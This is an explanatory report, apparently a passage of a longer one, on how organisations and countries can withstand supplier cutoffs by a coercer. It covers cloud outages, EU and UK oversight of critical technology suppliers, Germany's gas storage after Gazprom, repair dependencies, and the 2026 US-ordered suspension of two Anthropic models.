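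In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes disabled two of Amazon's three cloud zones in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a site in Bahrain. Whether or not Iran intended it, the strikes defeated backup plans that relied on spreading work between zones. The ride-hailing company Careem moved to other Amazon regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that some banks, hospitals and public agencies could not legally do the same because data-residency rules required them to keep their data in the country. Estonia avoided this problem by arranging legal protection in advance for the copies of its data in Luxembourg.

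### Can the other suppliers take over?

Suppose three suppliers hold 60, 25 and 15 percent of a market, and the largest stops. The other two supply 40 of every 100 units, so they would have to increase their output by 150 percent to meet all the demand. If each has enough spare capacity to increase its output by 20 percent, they can supply 48 units, and more than half of demand goes unmet.

In a market with several suppliers, one customer can switch easily, but customers can't all switch at once. A plan that works when a single company loses its supplier may therefore fail in a cutoff aimed at a whole country. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 72 percent of Europe's cloud market and the US government ordered all three to stop serving it, the remaining suppliers would have to grow by about 257 percent to replace them.

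A backup can also fail if it has too little spare capacity. Microsoft routes traffic to its office services through two separate gateway systems so that many of the services can move from one to the other. On 12 November 2026 one gateway was carrying extra traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, which had moved to it about 15 hours earlier. Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's servers were already out of use. The load triggered a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July, and servers began to freeze. Their traffic moved automatically to the remaining servers, which then froze too. Within two hours more than 80 percent were unresponsive, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage*.

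Teams could move away again and mostly kept working, but Exchange Online, the email service, could not, and its users had trouble for almost 24 hours. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both reported errors in their tools for reaching Microsoft email, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Switching between their AI models would therefore not have helped much.

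A customer can pay a second supplier to reserve capacity, but the reservation is worth little if the supplier sells the same spare capacity to ten customers and expects only one to need it.

### Two at once, one on standby, or only a contract

An organisation can run two suppliers all the time, keep a second one ready, or merely sign a contract for later. These arrangements have very different costs and weaknesses:

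| Arrangement | Cost | Likely switching time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two running at once | Close to double, if each can carry the full load | Seconds or minutes | A shared fault stops both, or the survivor is overloaded |
| One on standby | Copies of the data, some idle capacity and regular tests | Minutes to days | Old copies, or a switch that needs the failed supplier |
| Contract only | Little until use | Weeks or months | No capacity, no transferred data, untrained staff |

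In the bargaining example, a standby supplier that takes over after three days cuts leverage from €18 billion to €300 million. If it can carry only 40 percent of the load and the other 60 percent still takes 180 days to replace, leverage is about €10.9 billion. Without a standby, a contract that shortens the search for a replacement to 60 days cuts leverage to €6 billion.

Standby arrangements need rehearsal because their faults stay hidden until someone uses them. FireHydrant, which makes software for managing IT emergencies, copied its critical work to a second Amazon region and practised switching to it. *Durable under pressure* (Knepper, 2025) reports that the switch worked on the morning of the October outage, though Knepper works for Temporal, the company that provided the switching service. A few of Temporal's other customers had to wait several minutes longer because its automatic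 switch depended on the region they were trying to leave. Akamai, which sells competing cloud services, described a similar mistake, in which the written instructions for switching by hand required Amazon tools that were down.

There is little systematic evidence on how often organisations test a switch between suppliers or what a test costs. In the Finnish survey of food services, 63 percent had never tested their preparedness plan, which suggests that many organisations don't test a switch either. The expected cost of an outage sets an upper limit on sensible spending. TechTarget reported that a survey for the software company Splunk put the average cost of downtime at large companies at $540,000 an hour, though Splunk sells tools for preventing downtime. At that rate, a 15-hour outage costs $8.1 million. A company that expects one such outage every ten years could justify spending up to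 $810,000 a year to avoid it, including the cost of tests.

### Leaving a supplier

A customer can't switch quickly if only the old supplier's software can read its data. It needs regular exports in a documented format that other programs can open, and it should store them where the old supplier can't delete them. Nayara had no such copy of its email when Microsoft suspended its account.

Moving the data also takes time. The 10 petabytes that Ukraine moved to Amazon would have taken about three months over a dedicated connection of 10 gigabits a second, which helps explain the use of couriers.

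An exit plan sets out what to move first, where it will go, who will do the work and how long each step should take. EU rules require financial firms to have one for important technology services. The plan should also cover a sudden cutoff, since a coercer is unlikely to give a year's notice or help with the transfer.

In software escrow, the supplier deposits its source code, the human-readable instructions used to build the software, with a third party. The third party releases it to the customer under agreed conditions, usually if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A deliberate suspension may not meet those conditions, and a court could take months to decide whether it does. The customer also needs engineers who can run the code and computers to run it on. An old or incomplete deposit may not work at all, so the customer can pay someone to test it by building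 a working copy. If the threat comes from a foreign government, the third party should be outside that government's reach.

### More suppliers, more points of attack

A second supplier gives attackers another way in. If two suppliers each hold all of a customer's confidential files, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of leaking them, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Staff must also learn two systems and keep both up to date. Uptime Institute warns that extra layers of protection may not improve availability, because they make a system more complex. Amazon's and Microsoft's outages support that warning.

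It makes sense to duplicate only the essentials. A hospital might keep an encrypted second copy of its patients' allergies and current medicines with a different company, without copying twenty years of email. A simple fallback is also less likely to fail for the same reasons as the main system. If the hospital prints its medication list every evening, nurses can still use it when both suppliers are down.

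Some customers add suppliers without gaining a backup. If a hospital buys patient records from one company and laboratory software from another, neither company can replace the other. If each is unavailable 1 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, the hospital lacks at least one of them about 2 percent of the time. It has also given two companies the power to disrupt its work.

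## What can regulators do about suppliers that everyone depends on?

A bank worried about its cloud supplier can hire a second one, but it can't stop other banks from relying on the first, and it usually doesn't know which suppliers they use. The result is concentration risk, the danger of many organisations depending on the same few suppliers. Financial regulators can see more of these dependencies than any one bank can, and those in the EU and Britain have recently begun to oversee some of the suppliers directly.

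### Why banks choose the same supplier

Suppose ten banks can each buy computing from supplier A or supplier B. Each supplier has a 10 percent chance of a day-long outage in any year, and B charges each bank €1 million a year more. If all ten banks use A, an outage stops nearly every payment in the country, and the total loss is €500 million. If the banks split evenly, an outage at one supplier stops only five of them, many shoppers pay with another bank's card, and the total loss is €30 million.

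With all ten banks on A, the expected loss is €50 million a year. With an even split it is €6 million, even though two suppliers might fail instead of one. The country would avoid €44 million of losses for an extra €5 million in fees. But a bank that moved to B would pay €1 million more and be just as likely to have an outage, and most of the benefit would go to other banks' customers. The bank might even be worse off, because customers are more forgiving when every bank is down than when only theirs is.

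Banks also have little power over their suppliers. According to the preamble to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), cloud companies sell the same standard service to all kinds of customers, so financial firms often can't negotiate the terms they need or enforce the ones they have. Limiting how much business a firm may give one supplier would address the problem more directly, but EU lawmakers decided against strict limits to preserve freedom of contract and relied on planning duties and oversight instead.

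### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and mark the ones that support critical or important functions, such as payments. Before signing a new contract for such a function, the firm must consider how easily it could replace the supplier and whether it already depends on that supplier or a closely connected one.

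The firm also needs an exit plan for each of these functions, and must test and review it periodically. Its contract must require the supplier to return the data in an accessible format and to keep providing the service during a transition period.

National authorities also select some firms for a tougher test, in which specialists attack the firm's systems as a real intruder would. Suppliers that support critical functions have to cooperate. The largest banks must use only outside testers, and very small firms are exempt.

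#### How a supplier becomes critical

A critical third party is an outside supplier that regulators may oversee because its failure could disrupt a whole sector. In the EU, the agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities, decide which technology suppliers qualify. They consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. They also count indirect reliance, such as Coop's reliance on Kaseya through its payment supplier.

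On 18 November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities named 19 critical technology suppliers in their first round of designations under DORA. They had collected financial firms' registers, assessed suppliers together with national regulators, and given those they judged critical a chance to respond, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list in PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as the data-centre company Equinix, the telecoms group Orange, the financial data company Bloomberg and the consultancy Accenture. At least ten of the 19 belong to American groups.

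Cloudflare, which helps deliver many of the world's websites, is not on the list, although it had a global outage on the day the authorities published the list. They must update it every year, and a supplier can also apply to be added.

#### What the overseers can do

One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer for each supplier. The overseer can demand documents, question staff, inspect sites and recommend changes, for example to security updates, contract terms or the use of subcontractors. The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't. If it gives no adequate explanation, the overseer normally names it publicly.

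The overseer can fine a supplier that withholds information, refuses an inspection or fails to report on what it has fixed, but it can't fine one for rejecting a recommendation. The fine can be up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, charged daily for up to six months. A company with a turnover of €100 billion a year would pay at most €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million in total. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or stop their use of the service.

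A supplier based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of being designated critical, or EU financial firms must stop using it. The overseer can inspect a site outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authorities don't object.

### Britain and the United States

The UK parliament created a similar regime in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. They applied to no supplier until 13 July 2026, when the Treasury's designations of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle began, as announced in the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. All four were already on the EU's list.

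Before designating a supplier as a critical third party, the Treasury must consult the financial regulators and the supplier, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). The Treasury also tells the supplier which of its services are "material", because those face more detailed rules, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*.

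The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee the four companies. The companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators oversee only the services that the companies provide to finance, so a hospital that uses Amazon's cloud would benefit only if improvements made for banks also happen to help it.

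If a supplier breaks the rules, *Part XVIII Recognised investment exchanges, clearing houses, CSDs and other parties* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets a regulator publish a notice that bars the supplier from serving financial firms or bars firms from using it. The regulator must believe that the notice won't threaten financial stability, which would be hard to argue when the Treasury designated the supplier because so many firms rely on it.

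The United States has no comparable public list of critical suppliers. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking regulators examine companies that do certain work for banks, and the regulators use it to inspect large technology suppliers. The act doesn't cover the suppliers of insurers or stockbrokers. Other American rules mostly set requirements for how banks manage their suppliers, and it's up to the banks to pass those requirements on through contracts.

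### How long may a service be down?

British regulators require banks and many other financial firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the longest disruption the firm may allow. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that the firm must list everything the service depends on and show that it could stay within the tolerance in a "severe but plausible" scenario. The EU's rules let firms set their own recovery time targets.

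Suppose a bank sets a tolerance of 24 hours for delays to customers' payments and uses an outside company's AI model to check those payments for fraud. If the model is unavailable for five hours, the payments still go out that evening, within the tolerance. If the company withdraws the model permanently and the bank needs 30 days to install and test another, the bank exceeds its tolerance by 29 days.

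The bank also has an older, less precise fraud program that it can switch on within two hours. It holds back 2 percent of payments, or 4,000 a day, for staff to check. At five minutes each, the checks take 333 hours of work a day, which requires 42 people working eight hours each. If the bank has only 20 trained people, they can check 1,920 payments a day. By the end of the second day, some customers will have waited more than 24 hours, and the queue will keep growing. The bank would have to train 22 more people, or hold back fewer payments and accept more fraud.

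An impact tolerance can also reduce a coercer's leverage. If a bank could always restore payments within a day, a coercer could threaten it with only one day's losses. But this protection depends largely on which scenarios the bank and its regulator consider plausible. If they assume that a failed supplier always returns within hours, the bank can pass every test without being able to replace the supplier.

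Shelby also points out that a limit measured in hours will miss an AI model that keeps answering but gets worse. In his example, a lender starts serving a new group of customers, and its model still scores every loan application on time but less accurately. A coercer could exploit this by quietly degrading a service instead of stopping it. A bank could also set a tolerance for the share of wrong decisions, but it would need a way to detect them.

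### Do the rules cover AI companies?

A bank that rents access to an AI model has to treat it like any other technology service. DORA covers digital and data services that a supplier provides through computer systems on an ongoing basis, and a rented model fits that description. According to Shelby, Britain's FCA has said explicitly that its resilience rules apply to AI as they do to other technology.

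In July 2026 the EU's European Supervisory Authorities addressed frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026). The paper calls the existing rules technology-neutral and says that examinations of critical suppliers in 2027 should cover threats from AI. But it is almost entirely about criminals using AI to find and exploit weaknesses in banks' systems, and it offers little help to a bank that loses access to a model it depends on.

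The overseers can examine an AI company directly only if it is on the list of critical suppliers. The EU list had no company that mainly sells AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, when Reuters published *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* on 2 December 2026. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, but he gave no date. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

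Until then, the EU's rules reach these companies mainly through their customers' contracts. The July statement puts no new legal duties on them, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains. A bank may also get its model through Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which the overseers already examine, but the model's developer may be a company they don't examine.

Regulators designate suppliers based on how much the financial sector already relies on them. Francesco Mazzaferro, who heads the secretariat of the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors the whole financial system, said AI companies would become eligible as financial firms used more of their technology. Direct oversight will therefore tend to begin after banks have come to depend on a supplier, when switching is harder.

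#### What regulators say about concentration in AI

According to Shelby, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that relying on a few suppliers of AI models and computing could threaten the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, reached similar conclusions. The Financial Conduct Authority raised the same concern about retail finance in January 2026.

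In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, about three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI, but general-purpose models, including language models, accounted for only about a sixth of the uses. That share has probably grown since, but it doesn't measure how long firms would need to replace the models.

### Costs and early results

Suppliers pay the full cost of EU oversight through fees that rise with their turnover. They also pay for their own compliance staff, and suppliers from outside the EU pay to set up a subsidiary there if they don't have one. Good public figures for these costs are hard to find.

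All four companies that Britain designated made supportive statements in the government's press release, though Google Cloud added that the benefits depended on "effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement". Companies would be unlikely to criticize the policy in a government press release.

One reasonable objection is that cloud companies use the same systems for banks, hospitals and shops, so a change that suits banks may harm other customers. DORA gives a supplier 30 days to show such harm before the overseer issues a recommendation.

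The rules could also increase concentration. Suppose a supplier must spend €2 million a year to meet banks' contract terms and audits. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could easily afford this, but one with a turnover of €20 million would spend a tenth of it and might stop serving banks. Banks may also treat a place on the critical list as a mark of quality, although the FCA stresses that designation is not authorisation. This could be one reason AI companies want to be on the list, along with the prospect of one coordinated examination instead of many separate ones.

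It is too early to judge the results, because EU oversight is about a year old and British oversight is less than five months old. Reuters reported that outages at Google Cloud in October and Microsoft in November disrupted financial firms. Both companies were under EU and British oversight by then, so oversight doesn't prevent every failure, but nobody can count the failures it has prevented. A more useful test would be how many British banks stayed within their impact tolerances during Microsoft's 24-hour outage, and regulators could publish that number without naming the banks.

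### Could the rules stop a deliberate cutoff?

The rules help most when a supplier threatens to cut off service to get a higher price. The contract obliges it to keep serving the bank during the transition period, and a court can enforce that against its EU subsidiary. The supplier would also risk losing its other European customers.

But most companies would break the contract if their own government ordered a cutoff, much as Amsterdam Trade Bank's suppliers dropped it over sanctions. An EU subsidiary may not help much, because DORA lets suppliers run their services from anywhere, so the subsidiary may have no servers of its own, or no engineers who could keep the service running without the parent company.

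DORA's daily fines don't apply to a supplier that withdraws its service. Even if they did, the example company would pay at most €500 million, far less than the €18 billion of leverage in the earlier bargaining example. The strongest sanction in both the EU and Britain is to stop financial firms from using a supplier, which has no effect on a supplier that has already cut them off.

Under EU rules, a failing bank's technology contracts should prevent suppliers from suspending service because authorities have stepped in to rescue the bank or wind it down, as long as it keeps paying. Lawmakers could require a similar clause for political disputes. It might restrain a supplier that suspends service out of caution, as Microsoft seems to have done with Nayara, but it would be unlikely to override a direct order from the supplier's government.

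Exit plans are more useful against coercion, provided the bank already has its own copy of its data. The registers can also show governments which services would stop if one country's companies withdrew. But DORA requires each firm to assess only its own concentration risk, and a hundred banks could each name the same small supplier as their alternative without knowing that the others had too. The overseers would have to compare the plans to discover this.

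Regulators could also make the tests harder by asking each bank to show that it would stay within its impact tolerances if a critical supplier left without notice and refused to help with the move. Many banks would probably fail at first. Regulators would need to keep the individual results secret, because a coercer could use them to choose which banks to threaten.

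## What if the coercer also controls refilling and repair?

The bargaining formula, leverage = v × max(0, T − R), treats the days of cover (R) and the replacement time (T) as facts that the coercer has to accept. But a coercer who sells the fuel, owns the storage site or services the machines can change both. Suppose, as before, that each day of shortage costs the target €100 million, and that the target has 180 days of cover and needs 180 days to find a new supply:

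| What the coercer does | Days of cover | Replacement time | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only stops the service | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Also delays the replacement by 90 days | 180 | 270 | €9 billion |
| Keeps the reserve half full beforehand | 90 | 180 | €9 billion |
| Does both | 90 | 270 | €18 billion |

In the last case the coercer has as much leverage as it would have over a country with no reserve, even though the target has paid for 180 days of storage. If the reserve is half full, the coercer has to bear its own losses for only 90 days before the target runs short, instead of 180.

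Delaying the replacement usually means acting openly, for example by threatening the new supplier. Keeping a reserve low is easier to hide, because a company can say it didn't buy because prices were too high.

### Gazprom's gas stores in Germany

Germany can store about 251 terawatt-hours (TWh) of natural gas underground, more than any other EU country. Companies normally buy gas in summer, store it and sell it in winter, and until 2022 no law set how much they had to keep. The largest site, a former gas field at Rehden in the north, holds 44.7 TWh, nearly 18 percent of the total. It belonged to Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of the Russian state-controlled company Gazprom. Russia also supplied nearly 55 percent of Germany's gas, according to *Germany’s half-empty gas stores spark winter supply warnings* (Simsek, 2026). The Russian government could therefore influence both deliveries and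 a large part of the reserve.

In the summer of 2021, Gazprom's gas storage sites in Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and elsewhere in the EU were much emptier than other companies' sites, according to Enerdata's *Germany's energy regulator takes over Gazprom Germania*. The Dutch economy ministry said Gazprom "made no use" of its space at Bergermeer in the Netherlands that summer, according to Argus Media. German gas stocks that winter were the lowest in 15 years, which helped push prices to record highs. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

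A later Bundestag paper attributed the low stocks particularly to strategic behaviour by energy companies under Russian influence. Other owners faced the same prices and stored more, which supports this explanation. Rehden alone is weaker evidence because it fills and empties slowly, so traders tend to avoid it when they expect little profit from storing gas. On 1 July 2025, under German state ownership, it was about 2 percent full, and economy minister Katherina Reiche called filling it "uneconomic", Argus Media reported. A hostile owner can therefore empty a reserve without doing anything that looks unusual.

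#### The takeover and the filling law

Gazprom abandoned its German business in spring 2022, and the energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, took temporary control. The manager it appointed began pumping small amounts of gas into Rehden in May, according to Reuters' *Germany begins filling western Europe's biggest gas storage site* (2022). In November the state became the owner of the company, now called SEFE, according to the regulator's *Fiduciary management of SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH*.

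Meanwhile, parliament had passed a law requiring storage sites to be 80 percent full on 1 October, 90 percent on 1 November and 40 percent on 1 February. It took effect on 30 April 2022, according to the energy industry association BDEW (2022). The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiewirtschaftsgesetzes* (2022) sets out three steps for reaching the targets:

1. Companies fill the sites as usual. Trading Hub Europe, which runs the German gas market, also pays some of them to keep gas available for an emergency.
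2. If stocks are still falling behind, Trading Hub Europe offers more of these contracts.
3. If that isn't enough, it buys gas and stores it itself.

Trading Hub Europe can skip steps if necessary. A company that rents storage space and leaves it empty loses the space, so an owner or customer can no longer keep a site empty by holding the space.

Germany's total gas stocks met or exceeded the 2022 targets, although a few individual sites fell short, according to BDEW (2023). Germany refilled its stores while Russia was cutting off most of its pipeline gas, which is good evidence that the victim of a cutoff can rebuild a reserve without the coercer's help. But high prices had also led households and factories to use less gas, so the law was only part of the reason the stores filled.

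It was also costly. The bill estimated that Trading Hub Europe might need €15 billion in cash in the worst case, though it would get some of this back by selling the gas. According to the Bundesregierung's *Gasbeschaffung in Deutschland*, the opposition CDU/CSU complained that Trading Hub Europe's purchases had driven up the market price. When a buyer has to fill a store by a fixed date, sellers know they can charge more, and a coercer that still sells gas elsewhere can profit from the higher price too.

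Gas customers paid for the purchases through a levy. By early 2025 it was €2.99 per megawatt-hour, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue Verordnung zu Speichern könnte Gaspreis für Verbraucher senken*. At that rate, a house using 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about €60 before tax. t-online's *Schwarz-rote Koalition schafft Gasspeicherumlage ab* reports that the government abolished the levy from January 2026 and set aside €3.4 billion of federal money to settle the remaining costs. The full cost was higher than €3.4 billion because customers had been paying the levy since 2022.

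#### The rules in 2026

In 2025 the government lowered the November target to 80 percent for most sites and 45 percent for six slow ones, including Rehden, or about 70 percent overall. On 1 November 2026 the stores were 61.5 percent full, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany widely misses winter gas storage target, fuelling calls for mandatory filling* (2026).

This time the storage had no hostile owner, but traders put off buying because the Iran war had raised summer gas prices. The government also held back because it feared that sellers would raise prices if they knew the state had to buy. In late September, SEFE confirmed that the government had ordered it to store 8 TWh by mid-December (Wehrmann and Wettengel, 2026, *Germany orders state-owned gas importer to increase storage filling*). That is about 3 percent of Germany's storage capacity. By early December the stores were down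 to about 51 percent, according to Berliner Zeitung's *EU-Gasspeicher leeren sich so schnell wie seit zehn Jahren nicht*.

The regulator says supplies are secure because gas also arrives by pipeline, mainly from Norway, and by ship as liquefied natural gas (LNG). This is reasonable, since a country with several suppliers can replace any one of them sooner. But a half-empty store delivers gas more slowly, because its pressure falls as gas leaves. Storage and pipeline companies warned that this could cause difficulties in a cold spell, especially from February.

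The filling targets expire at the end of March 2027. The government wants to replace them with a state reserve of 24 TWh for use only in a declared gas emergency, and the cabinet approved a bill for it on 11 November. Setting up the reserve would cost €1.26–1.81 billion, according to Hansen's *Kabinett beschließt weitere Maßnahmen zur Sicherung der Gasversorgung* (2026). The bill puts the total yearly cost at €247–405 million, according to dpa's *Gasversorgung*. That is about €3–5 per resident.

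The German government plans to start building the reserve before the winter of 2027 and complete it over several years. It also wants to require gas suppliers to prepare for winter, but will first seek common EU rules. Germany could therefore spend at least one winter with no filling targets and only part of the reserve. Frontier Economics, which evaluated the options for the economy ministry, considered a state reserve workable but judged an obligation on suppliers much worse. AWP's *Deutsche Speicherbetreiber schlagen Gasreserve-Menge vor* reports that storage companies proposed a 78 TWh reserve costing €2–4 billion. A reserve of that size would protect Germany for longer, but the companies would also earn money from storing the gas.

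### What can be stored when the service can't?

Gas can be stored underground until winter, but people mostly use electricity, computing and expert work as they are produced. Batteries can store some electricity, but usually for hours rather than months. A server that sits idle today can't do twice as much work tomorrow, and a surgeon can't store up operations for a week when the hospital has no surgeon.

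A target can sometimes store the results of a service, such as a printed medication list or a translated manual. Otherwise it has to store the means of producing the service. Stored gas, for example, can fuel power stations. German gas power stations generated about 15 percent of the country's electricity in 2021 and can help restart the grid after a blackout.

In the formula, a tank of diesel increases R, whereas a spare machine reduces T because it lets the target restore the service sooner. A coercer who controls repairs can undo this by withholding any of the things that restoration needs:

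| Needed | How a supplier could block the repair | What the target could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | Refuse to sell them | Its own parts, at more than one site |
| Licences | Let them expire, or refuse to activate them on new machines | Permanent licences that work offline |
| Software updates | Withhold the version that a replacement part needs | Tested copies of each version |
| Access keys | Refuse to unlock the controls or decrypt the data | Its own administrator accounts and keys |
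| Documentation | Withhold settings and wiring diagrams | Offline and printed copies |
| Skilled crews | Tell its technicians to stay at home | Staff who have done the repair before |

One missing item can delay the whole repair. If a spare part takes 60 days to install and a crew arrives in five, but a court needs 200 days to make the supplier hand over a key, the service is down for at least 200 days, and buying a second spare part would not shorten the outage.

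A dispute in Poland shows how this might work. In 2022, several trains in Lower Silesia would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired hackers, who reported that the trains' software contained hidden locks, including one that used satellite positioning to detect when a train was at a competitor's workshop. The manufacturer, Newag, denied installing the locks. The hackers got the trains running again, but a railway could hardly rely on finding such people during a crisis.

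### The wait for a large transformer

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances and then supply homes and factories. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection*, large transformers take so long to deliver partly because manufacturers design each one for a particular site.

Before the pandemic, a large transformer usually took 7 to 14 months to arrive. It now takes well over 24 months in most major markets and up to 48 months for some specialised units, according to Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*. In the United States, the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid, according to a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported in Power Magazine. Wood Mackenzie saw signs of improvement that September, but in May 2026 ESS News' *US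 transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* reported that buyers of high-capacity units were waiting up to four years. Delays like these can happen without a coercer whenever orders exceed what the factories can handle.

Suppose a city loses a large transformer, and the shortage still costs it €1 million a day after engineers have rerouted what power they can. Over 128 weeks without a replacement, it would lose €896 million. A suitable spare that could be installed in 60 days would prevent €836 million of that loss. If the spare costs €8 million, interest and storage might come to €480,000 a year, so it would be worth having even if the city expected to need it only once in about 1,700 years.

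The grid can often carry enough power by another route, which makes a spare much less valuable. Cities can also share spares if their transformers are similar enough. One spare for ten cities works well against accidents, which rarely destroy two large transformers at once, but an attacker who knows about the arrangement can damage two.

### What an adversary can do that an accident can't

An adversary, unlike an accident, can wait until stocks are low. Last winter, ice in the Baltic shut a German LNG terminal for two or three weeks, and the icebreaker sent to clear the way broke down, according to the Green politician Michael Kellner. Germany managed without the terminal, but an adversary could cause a similar closure in February, when gas stores are emptier and deliver more slowly. If a reserve takes years to refill, as the American oil reserve probably will, an adversary has plenty of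 time to choose when to act.

An adversary who knows when a reserve will run out can also plan around that date. According to the German bill, its 24 TWh reserve would replace all pipeline imports from Norway for 20 days, or supply from Germany's LNG terminals for 40 days. Companies would also have their own stocks, but repairs at sea can take much longer. After a ship's anchor damaged the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia in October 2023, the pipeline stayed closed until April 2024. Governments have to publish some figures to get a budget approved, so the best protection against an adversary who reads them is to have further measures ready for when the reserve runs out.

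Repair may not end the danger either, because an adversary can cut the service again. Suppose a country has 30 days of reserves, takes 20 days to restore a service, and can refill its reserve by one day's supply every four days. After the first cutoff, it has 10 days' supply left. If the next cutoff comes 40 days after the repair, the reserve is back up to 20 days, which is just enough. The second cutoff empties it, and 40 days after service is restored it holds only 10 days' supply. A third cutoff then leaves the country without supplies for 10 days and costs it €1 billion. Every later cutoff at the same interval does the same damage. Faster refilling would help this country more than a slightly larger reserve.

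Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukrainian electricity equipment after crews repaired it. In December 2015, hackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine also attacked the repair process. They opened circuit breakers remotely, then erased computers and disabled the devices staff needed to close the breakers remotely. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A network without manual controls would have taken longer to recover.

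### Keeping refilling and repair out of the coercer's hands

Filling rules work only if someone is willing to buy when prices are high. Germany had a buyer for this purpose in 2026, but the government was reluctant to use it. Germany's rules also apply only on particular dates, so stocks can be very low at the end of winter without breaking them. The planned reserve would be better protected because companies couldn't draw on it for ordinary trade. Even a small amount that must stay in storage all year can limit how far a hostile owner can run down stocks.

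Ownership limits stop a coercer from controlling the reserve directly. In 2022 the EU began requiring storage operators to obtain certification, which authorities can refuse if the owner threatens security of supply. It would have been better to do this earlier, because Gazprom had already taken full control of the German storage business in a 2015 asset swap with Wintershall, a year after Russia annexed Crimea. When Germany later nationalised SEFE, it put in €6.3 billion of capital, though much of that covered the cost of replacing Russian gas. A friendly owner still needs a reason to fill the site, as Rehden's low level in 2025 shows.

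For machines, the equivalent is a repair crew that doesn't work for the supplier. Crews lose their skills if they only wait for a crisis, so the target should have them do some routine maintenance. Twenty technicians at €80,000 each would cost €1.6 million a year, and shortening the replacement time by even one day would reduce leverage by €100 million in the national example. The supplier may respond by charging more or refusing to honour its guarantee. Crews also need a way to diagnose faults without the supplier's tools, including any AI system they normally use for repairs.

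Keys and manuals cost little to store but are harder to protect. Anyone who steals a complete set could shut the system down, so it makes sense to divide a key between two officials and keep the copies offline. Software escrow can supply the code, but the crew still needs the keys and settings for its own installation.

The target can find out whether all this works by rehearsing a restart without the supplier. It would block the supplier's remote access, erase a test copy of the system and have its own staff rebuild it from the stored parts, software and manuals. The time they take is a much better estimate of T than a promise in a contract. An electricity company can't black out a city to rehearse, but it can check that a small power station starts without outside electricity and can then supply electricity to a larger one. It should also check where the fuel comes from. If the gas station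 needs electricity to pump its gas and the power station needs that gas to generate electricity, neither can start without a battery or a separate generator.

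## What happened when access to AI models was cut off?

On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off its two newest AI models for all customers worldwide because of a US government order. Customers use such models over the internet and have no copy of their own, so they had no reserve to draw on and nothing to repair. Two other disputes that year better show how long a customer needs to replace a model. The US Defense Department removed Anthropic's models from its systems, and OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor.

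### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, three days before the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong filters to block requests that could help with hacking. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to help defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter ordered it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail and, as Yasmine Abdillahi noted for the Atlantic Council, gave no date for restoring access.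 Anthropic disabled both models that day and kept its older ones running.

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that an order about foreigners stopped the service for Americans too because it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Paris. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the technology research firm Forrester, points out that the companies that host or resell the models, and the businesses that use them, would also have had to check people's nationality. A customer who bought Fable through two cloud companies would have lost it from both.

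#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

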